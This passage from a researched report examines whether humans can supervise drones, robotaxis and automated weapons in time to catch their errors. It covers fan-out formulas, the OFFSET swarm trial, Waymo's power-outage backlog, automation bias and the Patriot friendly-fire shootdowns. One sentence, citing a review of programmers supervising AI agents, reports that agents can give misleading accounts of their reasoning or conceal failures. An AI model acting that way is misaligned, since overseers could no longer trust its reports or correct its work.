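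Andreasen contrasts this with the US Army, where a drone crew may report a position by voice, send a screenshot to a headquarters and wait while someone retypes the coordinates into the artillery system. Both armies have a person check the target. At an exercise in Germany, a Ukrainian group about the size of a platoon stopped an American armoured brigade, which Andreasen credits to the group's shared data and delegated authority. This is one officer's interpretation of one exercise, but it suggests that much of the delay attributed to human judgement comes from passing messages.

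### Lost links, cables and slow missions

When jamming cuts a drone's link, the operator can no longer intervene, however far the drone still has to fly. If a drone loses its link 300 metres from a target and dives at 30 metres per second, it flies for 10 seconds with nobody able to stop it. The operator may have approved the target properly, but cannot call off the attack if a child runs into the road. Tracking software makes such attacks possible by holding the aim point through those last seconds.

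When the link holds, people can improve the attack as well as restrain it. Andreasen reports that experienced Ukrainian pilots often fly the final approach by hand because they hit more often than the tracking software does. They can adjust the aim point, cope with a partly hidden target and notice when the software is tracking the wrong object. These crews use the automatic mode mainly when the link begins to fail.

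Nobody can jam a fibre-optic cable, so an operator using one can control the drone until impact and still turn it away if they see a child. A signal crosses 20 kilometres of cable in about a ten-thousandth of a second. But the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, and it doesn't shorten the time the operator needs to understand the situation and choose what to do.

On slow missions, human review adds little time if the link is reliable. If a rescue drone searches for 30 minutes and its operator spends a minute on each of three possible sightings, the reviews add at most three minutes, or nothing if the drone keeps searching while it waits. The Cipher Brief's article on Ukraine recommends keeping human approval for slow, high-stakes decisions.

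According to the same article, cheap drones and AI have cut the time from detecting a target to attacking it from days to minutes. As armies speed up the other steps, human review takes up a larger share of the total time, even if the review itself takes no longer. A one-minute review adds almost nothing to a process that takes two days, but it is a fifth of one that takes five minutes.

### What to measure

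To find out where review is the real constraint, armies and civil operators would need to time both sides of the test in the same events. For the latency side, they could follow Fern and colleagues, who separately timed the alert, the call to the controller, the first command, the final command and the end of the manoeuvre. Timing should continue until the machine moves. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (2026), which deals with remotely controlled robots, warns against judging delay by software speed, because filtering, the robot's own movement and the returning video can matter more.

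Average response time can hide responses that come too late. A supervisor whose responses average 2.8 seconds passes a 4-second test, although some of those responses took more than 10 seconds. It is more useful to report the share of real events in which the response took longer than the time available, with separate figures for single and multiple targets and for good and jammed links.

Andreasen wants exercises to record the time from detection to a correct decision, the number of times someone copies data by hand, and whether a unit can carry on when its links degrade. The decision has to be correct because a unit can always improve its time by checking less carefully. Running the same events with and without review would show how many wrong attacks the reviewers prevented and how many targets escaped during review. If most of the delay came from retyping coordinates, an army could become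 much faster and still have a person check every target.

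## How many machines one person can supervise

A supervisor who could review one drone's action in time may be too late if fifteen others also need attention. Engineers use the term "fan-out" for the number of machines one person can supervise at a required level of performance.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed measuring a robot's autonomy by its neglect time. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define this as the expected time a person can ignore the robot before its performance drops below a chosen threshold. Interaction time is the expected time the person must then spend with the robot to bring it back to its peak. The formula is:

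fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The division gives the number of other robots the person can attend to while the first one runs alone, and the "plus one" counts the first robot.

Suppose a search drone can run alone for 300 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help, perhaps with a doubtful sighting. While it runs alone, the supervisor can help 15 others for 20 seconds each, so one person can supervise at most 16 drones. Helping all 16 takes up the whole 320-second cycle, which leaves no time to answer the radio or look twice at a picture.

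The supervisor also checks only one drone at a time. If all 16 need checking at once and each check takes 20 seconds, the last drone waits 300 seconds. A drone circling over a hillside just uses some battery while it waits. But if all 16 are about to act unless vetoed, and each leaves a 20-second window to intervene, the supervisor can check only one of them in time.

Requests don't have to arrive at the same moment to cause delays. If the times vary randomly around the same averages, following the exponential distribution that textbooks usually assume, queueing theory gives an average wait of 54 seconds with 16 drones, even though the supervisor is idle 14 per cent of the time. With eight drones, the average wait falls to 13 seconds and the supervisor is idle about half the time. This idle time is useful because it means the supervisor is more often free when a request arrives.

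Crandall and colleagues present the formula as an upper bound for identical robots that do not affect one another. For a mixed team, their test is whether each robot's neglect time is long enough for the person to deal with all the others. One faulty machine can therefore reduce the number that person can supervise. If a drone with a damaged sensor can run alone for only 30 seconds, its supervisor has time for just one other drone between visits, and must either ground the damaged one or hand over the other 14.

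A commander who sets a higher performance threshold has to accept shorter neglect times and so fewer drones per operator. Neglect time also shrinks in cluttered surroundings, so a ratio that works over open moorland may not work in a town.

### Why real ratios are lower

People take time to notice that a drone needs help, and more time to work out what is happening. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added these waits to the model and tested it in a simulation of identical, independent drones. Predicted capacity fell by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators had lost track of the situation. Even when operators needed only to veto (management by exception), capacity fell by 36 per cent. These cuts would reduce the ceiling of 16 drones to about five and ten respectively, although the percentages may not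 apply to other drones.

Operators can also misjudge how long a machine can operate unattended. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates the time a robot can operate unattended from the time its operator thinks it can. In the paper's experiment, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated fan-out, and the new model predicts that fan-out falls further as the gap between belief and reality grows. Suppose the search drones' operator thinks they can operate unattended for only 120 seconds. If the operator checks each drone that often, they can handle seven instead of 16. An operator who overestimates that time can take on more drones, but some will get stuck or go wrong before anyone checks them.

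*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared the formula's answer with what pilots knew about their drones. Six experienced pilots used a mixed-reality headset to supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting city buildings, for seven minutes each time. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for about 25 seconds. The formula without its "plus one" gave a fan-out of 10.6.

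The researchers stopped each session three times, hid the display and asked the operator about the mission and the drones, such as how many drones had halted and why. Scores on questions about the drones' status averaged 0.86 out of 1 with five drones, 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. Most of the drop in scores therefore occurred at or below the fleet size that the formula recommended.

Pilots supervising fifteen drones knew much less about which ones were in trouble, but the inspection totals did not show this. Each drone inspected an average of 40 points in a fleet of five and 38 in a fleet of ten, so doubling the fleet nearly doubled the total. With fifteen drones the total rose again, although the average fell to 32 per drone, perhaps partly because few of the 532 points were left. A company that measured only inspections would conclude that fifteen was the best number.

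With five drones, the pilots rearranged routes to finish sooner, but with fifteen, several mostly left the drones alone and responded to alerts. One licensed pilot said that five would be comfortable and ten "pushing it", and that he would fly fifteen only in a simulator. Six people are too few to establish a limit, and Xu and colleagues expect it to be lower for real fleets, because delays and poor video would make each interaction longer.

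### The OFFSET swarm

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer yes to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* They studied one team at the final exercise of OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms in cities, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Small drones and wheeled robots searched a mock town for information, hazards and a high-value target. The two commanders, who took turns, were developers of the system and practised with it for three to eight hours a week.

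The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a miniature of the town, and did not steer the vehicles. Instead, the commander typically ordered a group to survey a building, and software chose suitable vehicles nearby and planned their routes. The team also prepared mission plans beforehand. On 16 November, a plan to send out 91 real vehicles contained eight such commands. As long as everything worked, the commander had only eight jobs to supervise, so one person could exceed a limit calculated robot by robot.

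The team measured workload on 12 shifts with very different mixes of vehicles. Some of them were:

| Shift in November 2021 | Real vehicles | Simulated vehicles | Overload readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 3 p.m. | 0 | 26 | 72 of 761 (9.5%) |
| 13th | 74 | 20 | 25 of 1,123 (2.2%) |
| 16th | 91 | 30 | 127 of 1,648 (7.7%) |
| 17th, 2 p.m. | 31 | 0 | 0 of 757 |
| 18th, 10 a.m. | 27 | 0 | 25 of 1,094 (2.3%) |
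| 18th, 1.30 p.m., two commanders | 140 | 50 | 0 of 1,046 (one commander only) |

These figures count the vehicles available, not those moving at once. Batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes, and the exercise's mock enemies disabled many vehicles soon after launch. On 17 November one commander had more than 100 vehicles on tasks at the same time, but all of them were simulated.

Across the 12 shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable readings, or about 3 per cent, showed overload. Each reading covered five seconds, so overload lasted about half an hour in total. The rate was higher in some periods. On 16 November, when visitors came to watch and the team kept as many vehicles moving as it could, 16 per cent of readings in the first 35 minutes showed overload.

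Overload depended on more than the size of the swarm. The highest share of overload in the table came from a run with only 26 vehicles, all simulated. The longest unbroken overload, just over four minutes, came on 17 November, when the radio network was failing and hardly any vehicles were moving. The commanders said they worked hardest when they could not rely on the software to choose vehicles and had to pick them one by one. That fits the fan-out formula, in which interaction time matters as much as the number of machines.

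### What the OFFSET readings leave out

The researchers did not measure the commanders' visual workload, because an eye tracker would not fit with the headset. They instead used a constant average from an existing model of one person supervising one large drone, so their estimate could not show when a commander had too much to look at. This is a serious gap because the job consists largely of watching a display, and one commander rated vision as the largest part of his or her workload.

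The researchers also modelled the workload from speaking on six of the 12 shifts, after equipment problems and an experimenter's mistake. The noise meter, used to estimate listening and mental effort, kept failing. On the five shifts when it produced usable data, only about a fifth of its readings were good, and the researchers replaced the rest with random values drawn around the average of the good ones. Heart rate and breathing were measured, but stress seems to have raised the estimates of physical effort. The 3 per cent figure could therefore be too low or too high.

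Adams and colleagues measured the commanders' effort but did not plant errors to see how many they noticed, so even perfect readings would not show whether a commander could catch a machine's mistakes. The exercise also made recognition easy, because printed square codes stood in for civilians, enemies and bombs, and the software looked up each code in a table. With real camera images, the software might mistake a farmer for a gunman, and the commander, who saw an icon on a model town and usually no live video, would have had little chance of noticing the mistake.

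A mission can succeed even when its supervisor has lost control of part of it. At one point the positions on the display were at least half a minute out of date, but the team kept assigning tasks. "We were flying blind," one commander said. On 17 November, in strong winds, drones of one older model began falling soon after launch. The commander was not receiving their positions and did not start recalling them until about six minutes after launch. Although one person commanded 100 robots, other people helped keep the exercise safe, including spotters in the field and staff who changed batteries.

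### When the number of drones changes

A supervisor's fleet can grow or shrink during a shift, as drones fail or a colleague hands some over. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affected the workload of 34 people recruited online. Participants watched seven-second clips of coloured drones crossing a map. One drone vanished partway through, and participants had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7.

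In one experiment, 16 people watched clips of swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number of drones stayed the same or changed by two between clips. In the other, 18 people watched swarms of 8 to 24, and the number changed by up to 16. After a small increase, people generally rated their workload the same as or lower than when the number had stayed constant. After a small decrease, they rated it the same or higher, as if some of the earlier effort had carried over.

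These differences in workload faded when the number changed by eight or more. Hunt and colleagues had originally predicted the opposite, that larger changes would affect workload more. They suggest that a large change "shocks" people into a mental reset. Accuracy still fell after large increases and improved after large decreases, and several participants described sudden increases as stressful.

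The paper gives no significance tests, and spotting a missing dot for seven seconds is very different from commanding drones for a shift. Software could do most such monitoring, according to the paper. The experiments are still a reason to be careful with handovers. A supervisor who can manage 16 drones after building up to that number may do worse when suddenly taking over eight from a colleague, so a drones-per-supervisor ratio tested only with a fleet of constant size is incomplete.

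### Air taxis, police drones and fighter pilots

Civil aviation is moving cautiously. NASA and Wisk Aero, which is developing an autonomous aircraft, have simulated one ground supervisor overseeing three aircraft (Ryan, 2026, *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*). The aircraft flew set routes between two airfields in the San Francisco Bay Area, among conventional traffic, and the supervisor spoke to air traffic controllers during routine flights and emergencies. The researchers measured response times, task delays, awareness and workload, but the July announcement gave no results, so it does not yet show that one person can safely supervise three aircraft.

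Police forces have a more immediate reason to raise the ratio. Many American forces now keep drones in docks around a city and send them to emergency calls. Adam Bry, the head of the drone maker Skydio, says finding staff is the main barrier to starting such a programme. Police1's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (2026) reports his argument that a network might find 15 operators for 15 drones but would find it far harder to recruit 44, let alone 168. He said that more than 100 agencies already had the federal regulator's permission to fly several drones per operator. Bry's company sells the drones, and a staff shortage explains why forces want a higher ratio without showing that one person can handle it.

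His figures on reliability are more useful for that question. About one flight in 100 used to end with the drone unable to land in its dock, and the rate is now about one in 1,000. If 168 drones each made ten flights a day, failed landings would fall from about 17 a day to fewer than two. Each failure avoided means one less interruption for a supervisor watching other drones. However, an operator may also be talking to officers and studying video for evidence, which takes far longer than a landing.

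Fighter pilots have even less attention to spare. The US Air Force plans to have them direct Collaborative Combat Aircraft, large armed drones that fly alongside crewed jets, starting with F-22 pilots. On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition official, warned a conference that "we risk drowning people in the data" once all the sensors are connected, as Trevithick (2026) reports in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*. Past proposals have ranged from three to eight drones per fighter, and the ratio the Air Force now expects is unclear.

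The formula assumes the supervisor has nothing else to do. In the earlier example, each drone takes 20 seconds of every 320, or a sixteenth of the supervisor's time. If flying the fighter takes three quarters of a pilot's attention, the pilot can supervise at most four of those drones, and possibly none during a dogfight.

Cropsey proposes making the pilot's decisions simple and largely intuitive, like using a phone. This would shorten each interaction and let one pilot supervise more drones. But he was speaking about lethal decisions, and a simpler display may leave out the information a pilot needs to recognize a wrong target. Shorter interactions help only if the pilot can still make the same judgement.

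### The San Francisco power cut

Robotaxis are the clearest example of a ratio that worked on average and then failed. Waymo's cars drive themselves but can request advice from remote staff. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 such staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is one person for about 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once. The ratio can be this high because the staff answer requests and do not watch the cars continuously.

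If each car asks for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, 3,000 cars would keep 25 people busy on average, so 70 people would be ample. But if 700 cars ask at once, each of the 70 has ten requests, and the last car in each queue waits four and a half minutes, even though the hourly average might barely change.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its driverless cars to treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops, but the cars sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Some answers came late, and waiting cars added to the congestion.

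A Waymo director told San Francisco supervisors that the cars coped well early in the December power outage, but that remote checks became overloaded as it continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Wang (2026) reports in *SF leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during Dec. power outage* that city officials cited company data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. The surge also delayed answers on the hotline that emergency crews use to reach Waymo, according to the city's transport authority, SFCTA, so crews who needed a car moved had trouble reaching the company.

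Queueing may not explain every delay. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have had trouble reaching anyone. Waymo says its connection typically has a one-way delay of a quarter of a second or less, so ordinary lag was not the problem. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

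The formula assumes that machines are independent, but during the power cut many cars requested help at once, and stopped cars then blocked others. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, staff may have to move particular cars first to clear such a jam, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Many drones could also need help at once, because a jammer can cut every link in a valley and fog can obscure every camera's view.

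Waymo paused the service and told its cars to park. It then began giving them information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", which should mean fewer requests. This moved part of a decision that people had been making car by car into instructions that the company sets beforehand. The change is sensible if the cars are good at crossing dark junctions, and the 7,000 crossings suggest that they usually are, but it also removes a check that Waymo had introduced out of caution.

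Everyone could see the backlog because the cars waited for confirmation. If the cars had instead proceeded unless a supervisor vetoed them, traffic would have flowed better, but many actions would have gone ahead unreviewed, as with the guns defending a city.

### What would settle a safe ratio

Anyone setting a ratio of machines to supervisors needs to know how often the machines need help, how long each case takes and how often several need help at once. Companies have this information but rarely share it. Senator Edward Markey asked seven makers of autonomous vehicles about their remote staff, and none disclosed how often those staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

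For simultaneous requests, the limit depends on the intervention window instead of neglect time:

number one person can review = intervention window ÷ interaction time

If several drones need attention at the same time, and each review takes 20 seconds of a 60-second window, a supervisor can review only three. The fan-out formula gave a limit of 16. If a jammer or a bad software update could affect all 16 together, the operator should either assign three to each supervisor or make sure the other 13 can wait safely. A rescue drone can usually circle or land, but an interceptor with a missile approaching has no safe way to wait, so its supervisor needs either a smaller group or good rules set in advance.

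Choosing a ratio of drones to supervisors also requires a test with planted errors. Supervisors would run 5, 10 and 15 drones in realistic conditions, and some drones would make mistakes that triggered no alert, such as marking a farm truck as a launcher. Researchers would count how many mistakes the supervisors stopped in time and how many correct actions they stopped. The tests should include sudden handovers, failing links and shifts long enough for attention to fade, and should use ordinary operators rather than the people who built the system.

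The people responsible would then have to decide what share of errors they can accept, which depends on whether a mistake wastes a medical kit or kills someone. They would also need different ratios of drones to supervisors for different conditions, and a rule for reducing the number of drones in the air when conditions worsen. One supervisor might safely supervise ten drones over open hills in clear weather but only three over a town in fog.

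## Whether supervisors catch machine errors in time

A supervisor with few drones and plenty of time can still fail to stop a drone's mistake. Their attention may drift, or they may trust the machine too much to question it. They may lack the information to see that it is wrong, or the intervention window may close before they act. Each failure needs a different remedy. For example, a louder alarm might rouse a supervisor who has stopped watching, but it won't help one who is watching and believes a false label.

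### Drifting attention

Psychologists began to study this problem during the Second World War because radar operators on long patrols were missing submarines. Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer tick round a blank dial for two hours and report whenever it jumped a double step. They missed more of the jumps after the first half hour. Researchers have since found the same decline in people who watch for network intrusions, supervise partly automated trains or monitor industrial plants.

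The psychologist Raja Parasuraman showed that being busy can impair monitoring as much as being bored. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people use a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while software checked the aircraft's systems for faults, and they had to step in when the software missed one. For some people the software's reliability stayed constant, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant software were much worse than the others at catching its failures. But when monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied.

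Parasuraman used the term "complacency" for people's poor monitoring of automation. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed later experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and practice alone did not eliminate it. A fighter pilot who is also directing drones is therefore at risk. A supervisor on the ground with nothing else to do should be less prone to it, at least for a while.

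Supervisors probably miss more machine errors when those errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. If a drone's software makes one mistake in every 1,000 decisions and its supervisor sees one decision a minute, the mistakes will be nearly 17 hours apart on average.

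Better software can therefore make a supervisor more likely to miss each remaining error, but still reduce the total number missed. Suppose the software improves from ten errors per 1,000 decisions to one, and the supervisor's miss rate doubles from 30 to 60 per cent as a result. The number of missed errors per 1,000 decisions falls from 3 to 0.6. The danger comes when an army sees the improvement and gives the software a harder job, assuming the supervisor is as alert as before.

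### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It leads people to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or to do something wrong because the machine recommended it.

In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how well students caught a computer aid's errors during a simulated flight task. Some students had an aid that was usually right, and others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to mention a problem, students who relied on it missed the problem 41 per cent of the time, while students without an aid missed the same problems 3 per cent of the time. When the aid recommended something wrong, 65 per cent of responses followed it, although the gauges showed it was wrong and the students knew the gauges were always accurate.

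Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, that it occurs in teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. A second person at the console is therefore a weaker safeguard than it seems, because both people may accept the same machine error.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, is the largest test in a military setting. It surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain, and asked them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave a first answer, received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer.

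People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little more were the most likely to defer to it, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and people's confidence in their own ability also affected whether they changed their answers. The participants were members of the public and no lives were at stake, so the study cannot give an error rate for trained crews. It does suggest that a short introductory course could do harm if it makes wary operators too trusting and teaches them nothing further.

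### Missing information

Even an attentive and sceptical supervisor may have no way to tell that the machine is wrong. The OFFSET commanders, for example, usually saw icons instead of live video.

Handing a task to a machine can also weaken a person's understanding of it. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people do a navigation task with an automated adviser, which then failed. The people who understood the situation least took longest to make decisions after the failure. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of understanding mainly to people watching for the adviser's answer instead of working out their own, and found that it depended heavily on how much control people had kept.

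The same thing is happening to programmers who supervise AI agents, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues reviewed. Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Agents can also give misleading accounts of their reasoning or conceal failures. A drone supervisor who judges the software by its confidence score has the same problem, because the score comes from the software being judged.

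### The closing window

Sometimes the supervisor notices the error, doubts the machine and has the right information, but too late to correct it. Pilots' measured response times show that this can easily happen, even to someone who is already looking.

Inattention makes this worse. If a drone signals its target 20 seconds before releasing its weapon and the supervisor needs 12.5 seconds to stop it, the supervisor has 7.5 seconds to spare. A supervisor who looks up eight seconds late can't stop it in time, even without making any further mistakes. An investigator would record a missed deadline, although the cause was inattention.

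### The Patriot and the Tornado

All four failures are relevant to two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq involving the Patriot, an American missile system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. An operator must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), engineers took the automatic mode's logic from Safeguard, a system designed to fight off a nuclear attack at the edge of space. The Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley, a US Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence systems, had argued since the Patriot's early days against using the automatic mode at those altitudes.

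The first accident occurred at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, as two British Tornado jets returned to their base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the second Tornado began its descent. Its flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew saw the symbol for one coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the aircraft an electronic identification request and received no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen.

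The crew had about a minute to decide, much longer than the ten seconds Jacqueline Viteznik gave in her argument for a five-second pause. A minute was enough time to check something, if the crew had had a reason and a way to check.

They had little of either. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that set off no cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They could not see the wider picture of the airspace that might have told them a friendly jet was on its way home. (The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, by which it meant that the battery was working alone, not that the missile launched itself.)

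The Army's training also contributed to the error, because it taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The British inquiry also thought that whoever programmed the criteria beforehand should have made them much tighter. They covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when the crew needed only the ones Iraq might have. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had acted within the rules of engagement. The British inquiry considered those rules one of the causes, because they were too weak to stop a crew from shooting at a friendly aircraft they had misidentified.

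### The Patriot and the F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left the systems in automatic mode but ordered the launchers to standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

About ten days later, a Patriot's radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

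The interceptor's own seeker switched on near the expected target, a missile, but detected a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Nathan White. Official accounts usually say that the Patriot misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's later account, the crew were never thinking about the jet, and he doubts that they knew what they had hit. If he is right, studying the aircraft on the screen more closely would not have helped them, because they needed a way to find out that the missile was not real.

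The military investigation traced the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*). An Army board held that there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight, a judgment Hawley calls hindsight. The standby order is more instructive because it was a human step that commanders had added to an automatic system. The step failed because the same words had come to mean both "prepare" and "fire."

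### Why the crews trusted it

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during the 30-day campaign. Patriots shot down two of those flights, or about one in 20,000. But American units made 11 engagements in all, so 18 per cent of them were against friendly aircraft. When real enemies are this rare, even a tiny rate of false alarms produces a large share of the alarms. A crew that had heard only the one-in-20,000 figure would have had good reason to trust the system, but would have been badly misled about what an alarm meant.

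The board judged eight of the Patriot's nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But it criticized the procedures for being largely automatic and suited to a heavy missile attack, when friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

A series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot's software could misclassify what it tracked, according to Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Neither software updates nor operator training fully fixed this. After apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 made the Army confident, it gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced people. The Army's inquiry criticised training built on "rote drills". Crews had also spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had weakened, according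 to a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

The general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that the Army was expecting crews to do something people are very bad at. He has come to think that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

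### What changed afterwards

The most immediate change came after the second accident, when the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, so the order in effect took the Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more Iraqi missiles came. The restriction was still in force when he wrote in 2017.

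The Army also gave the chain of command more oversight of launches. It added cases like the two accidents to its training and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. In tests of later software, crews kept making the same kinds of errors, especially when events did not go as expected.

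The Royal Air Force commander who reviewed the inquiry wanted every crew to check its aircraft's identification equipment with a controller after take-off, and to have a cockpit warning for every type of failure. These may be the best of the changes, since they give the crew better information without requiring extra vigilance.

The Tornado inquiry is clearer than most about what the machine did. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the incident to many problems, some systemic, and TWZ had earlier examined the strain on the crews who run warships' combat centres. This coverage describes overstretched people and unreliable information but does not establish that the crew deferred to a faulty recommendation, so the case is evidence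 about friendly fire more than about automation bias.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

Requiring approval does not remove these problems. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into Lavender, software that, according to six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. At one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer, who described himself as a "stamp of approval", said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike and handled dozens a day.

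The sources said officers mainly checked that the target was a man, because the militant groups had no women in their fighting ranks. They also said the army examined a sample of several hundred names early in the war, found the software about 90 per cent accurate, and then allowed officers to rely on it. If those figures are right, about ten of every hundred names were wrong, and the check could catch only the women among them. A man whose name or phone resembled a militant's would pass, however long the officer looked at the screen. The officers did have too little time, but the larger fault was that they had been given no check that could expose this error.

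The Israeli military disputed the account, saying that it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, and that its information systems were only tools for analysts. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it met the requirements of international law. The two accounts cannot both fully describe what officers did. Records of how long each review took and how often reviewers rejected a name would do much to settle the dispute.

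People who use AI agents in ordinary work also develop what Mitchell and colleagues describe as "approval fatigue". They click through one request after another and stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

### Training and practice errors

General training does little to prevent automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither practice nor instructions prevent it, so a briefing that tells operators to stay sceptical will probably have no lasting effect.

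Training that lets people see the machine fail works better. In 2008 Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey ran an experiment in which 24 people controlled a simulated plant with an automated adviser. Those who had experienced rare failures of the adviser in training checked its later advice more thoroughly. They did not check everything, and the sample was small, but the training rightly targets the belief that the machine does not need checking. It would have suited the Patriot crews, whose organisation did not tell them about test results showing that the system made mistakes.

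Hawley sees a limit to simulators because the extreme situations in which a person most needs to intervene are the hardest to rehearse. A crew that has practised on ten planted errors may learn to recognise only those ten.

Airports use planted errors on the job as well as in training. Their X-ray machines sometimes insert a picture of a gun or bomb into the image of a real bag and record whether the screener reports it. This makes threats seem less rare and shows managers which screeners miss them. In a 2007 study, Wolfe's group found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and immediate feedback helped people find more rare targets afterwards. Drone units could also plant errors during operations, provided that missing one could never lead to a real launch. Given what happened to the F/A-18, false missiles should not be shown on the screen of a battery in automatic mode.

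### Alerts and explanations

An alert helps a supervisor whose attention has wandered only if the system detects that something is wrong. When a system misclassifies a Tornado jet as a missile, nothing triggers an alert about the error, and the system warns the supervisor of a missile instead.

Alerts can also make people stop checking for themselves. In Skitka's experiment, students with an alerting system missed far more of the events it failed to report than students without one. People in a hurry may also dismiss the alerts they do get, as American staff did before the Minab strike. The most useful alerts come from an independent source, such as a second sensor that disagrees with the first.

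Explanations have been a disappointing way to help people catch machine errors. In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that showing people an AI system's reasons made them more likely to accept its answer, whether or not it was right. An explanation can sound sensible even when the system has misread an image. In a study published the same year, Zana Buçinca and colleagues had more success with designs that made people think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the machine's. People relied less on wrong advice but liked these designs least, and the extra step takes time that an operator with a six-second window doesn't have.

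For slower decisions, an analyst could say what is in the picture before seeing the software's label, and the system could flag any disagreement. This is worth the extra time because it adds an independent judgement instead of a repeat of the software's.

### Shorter shifts

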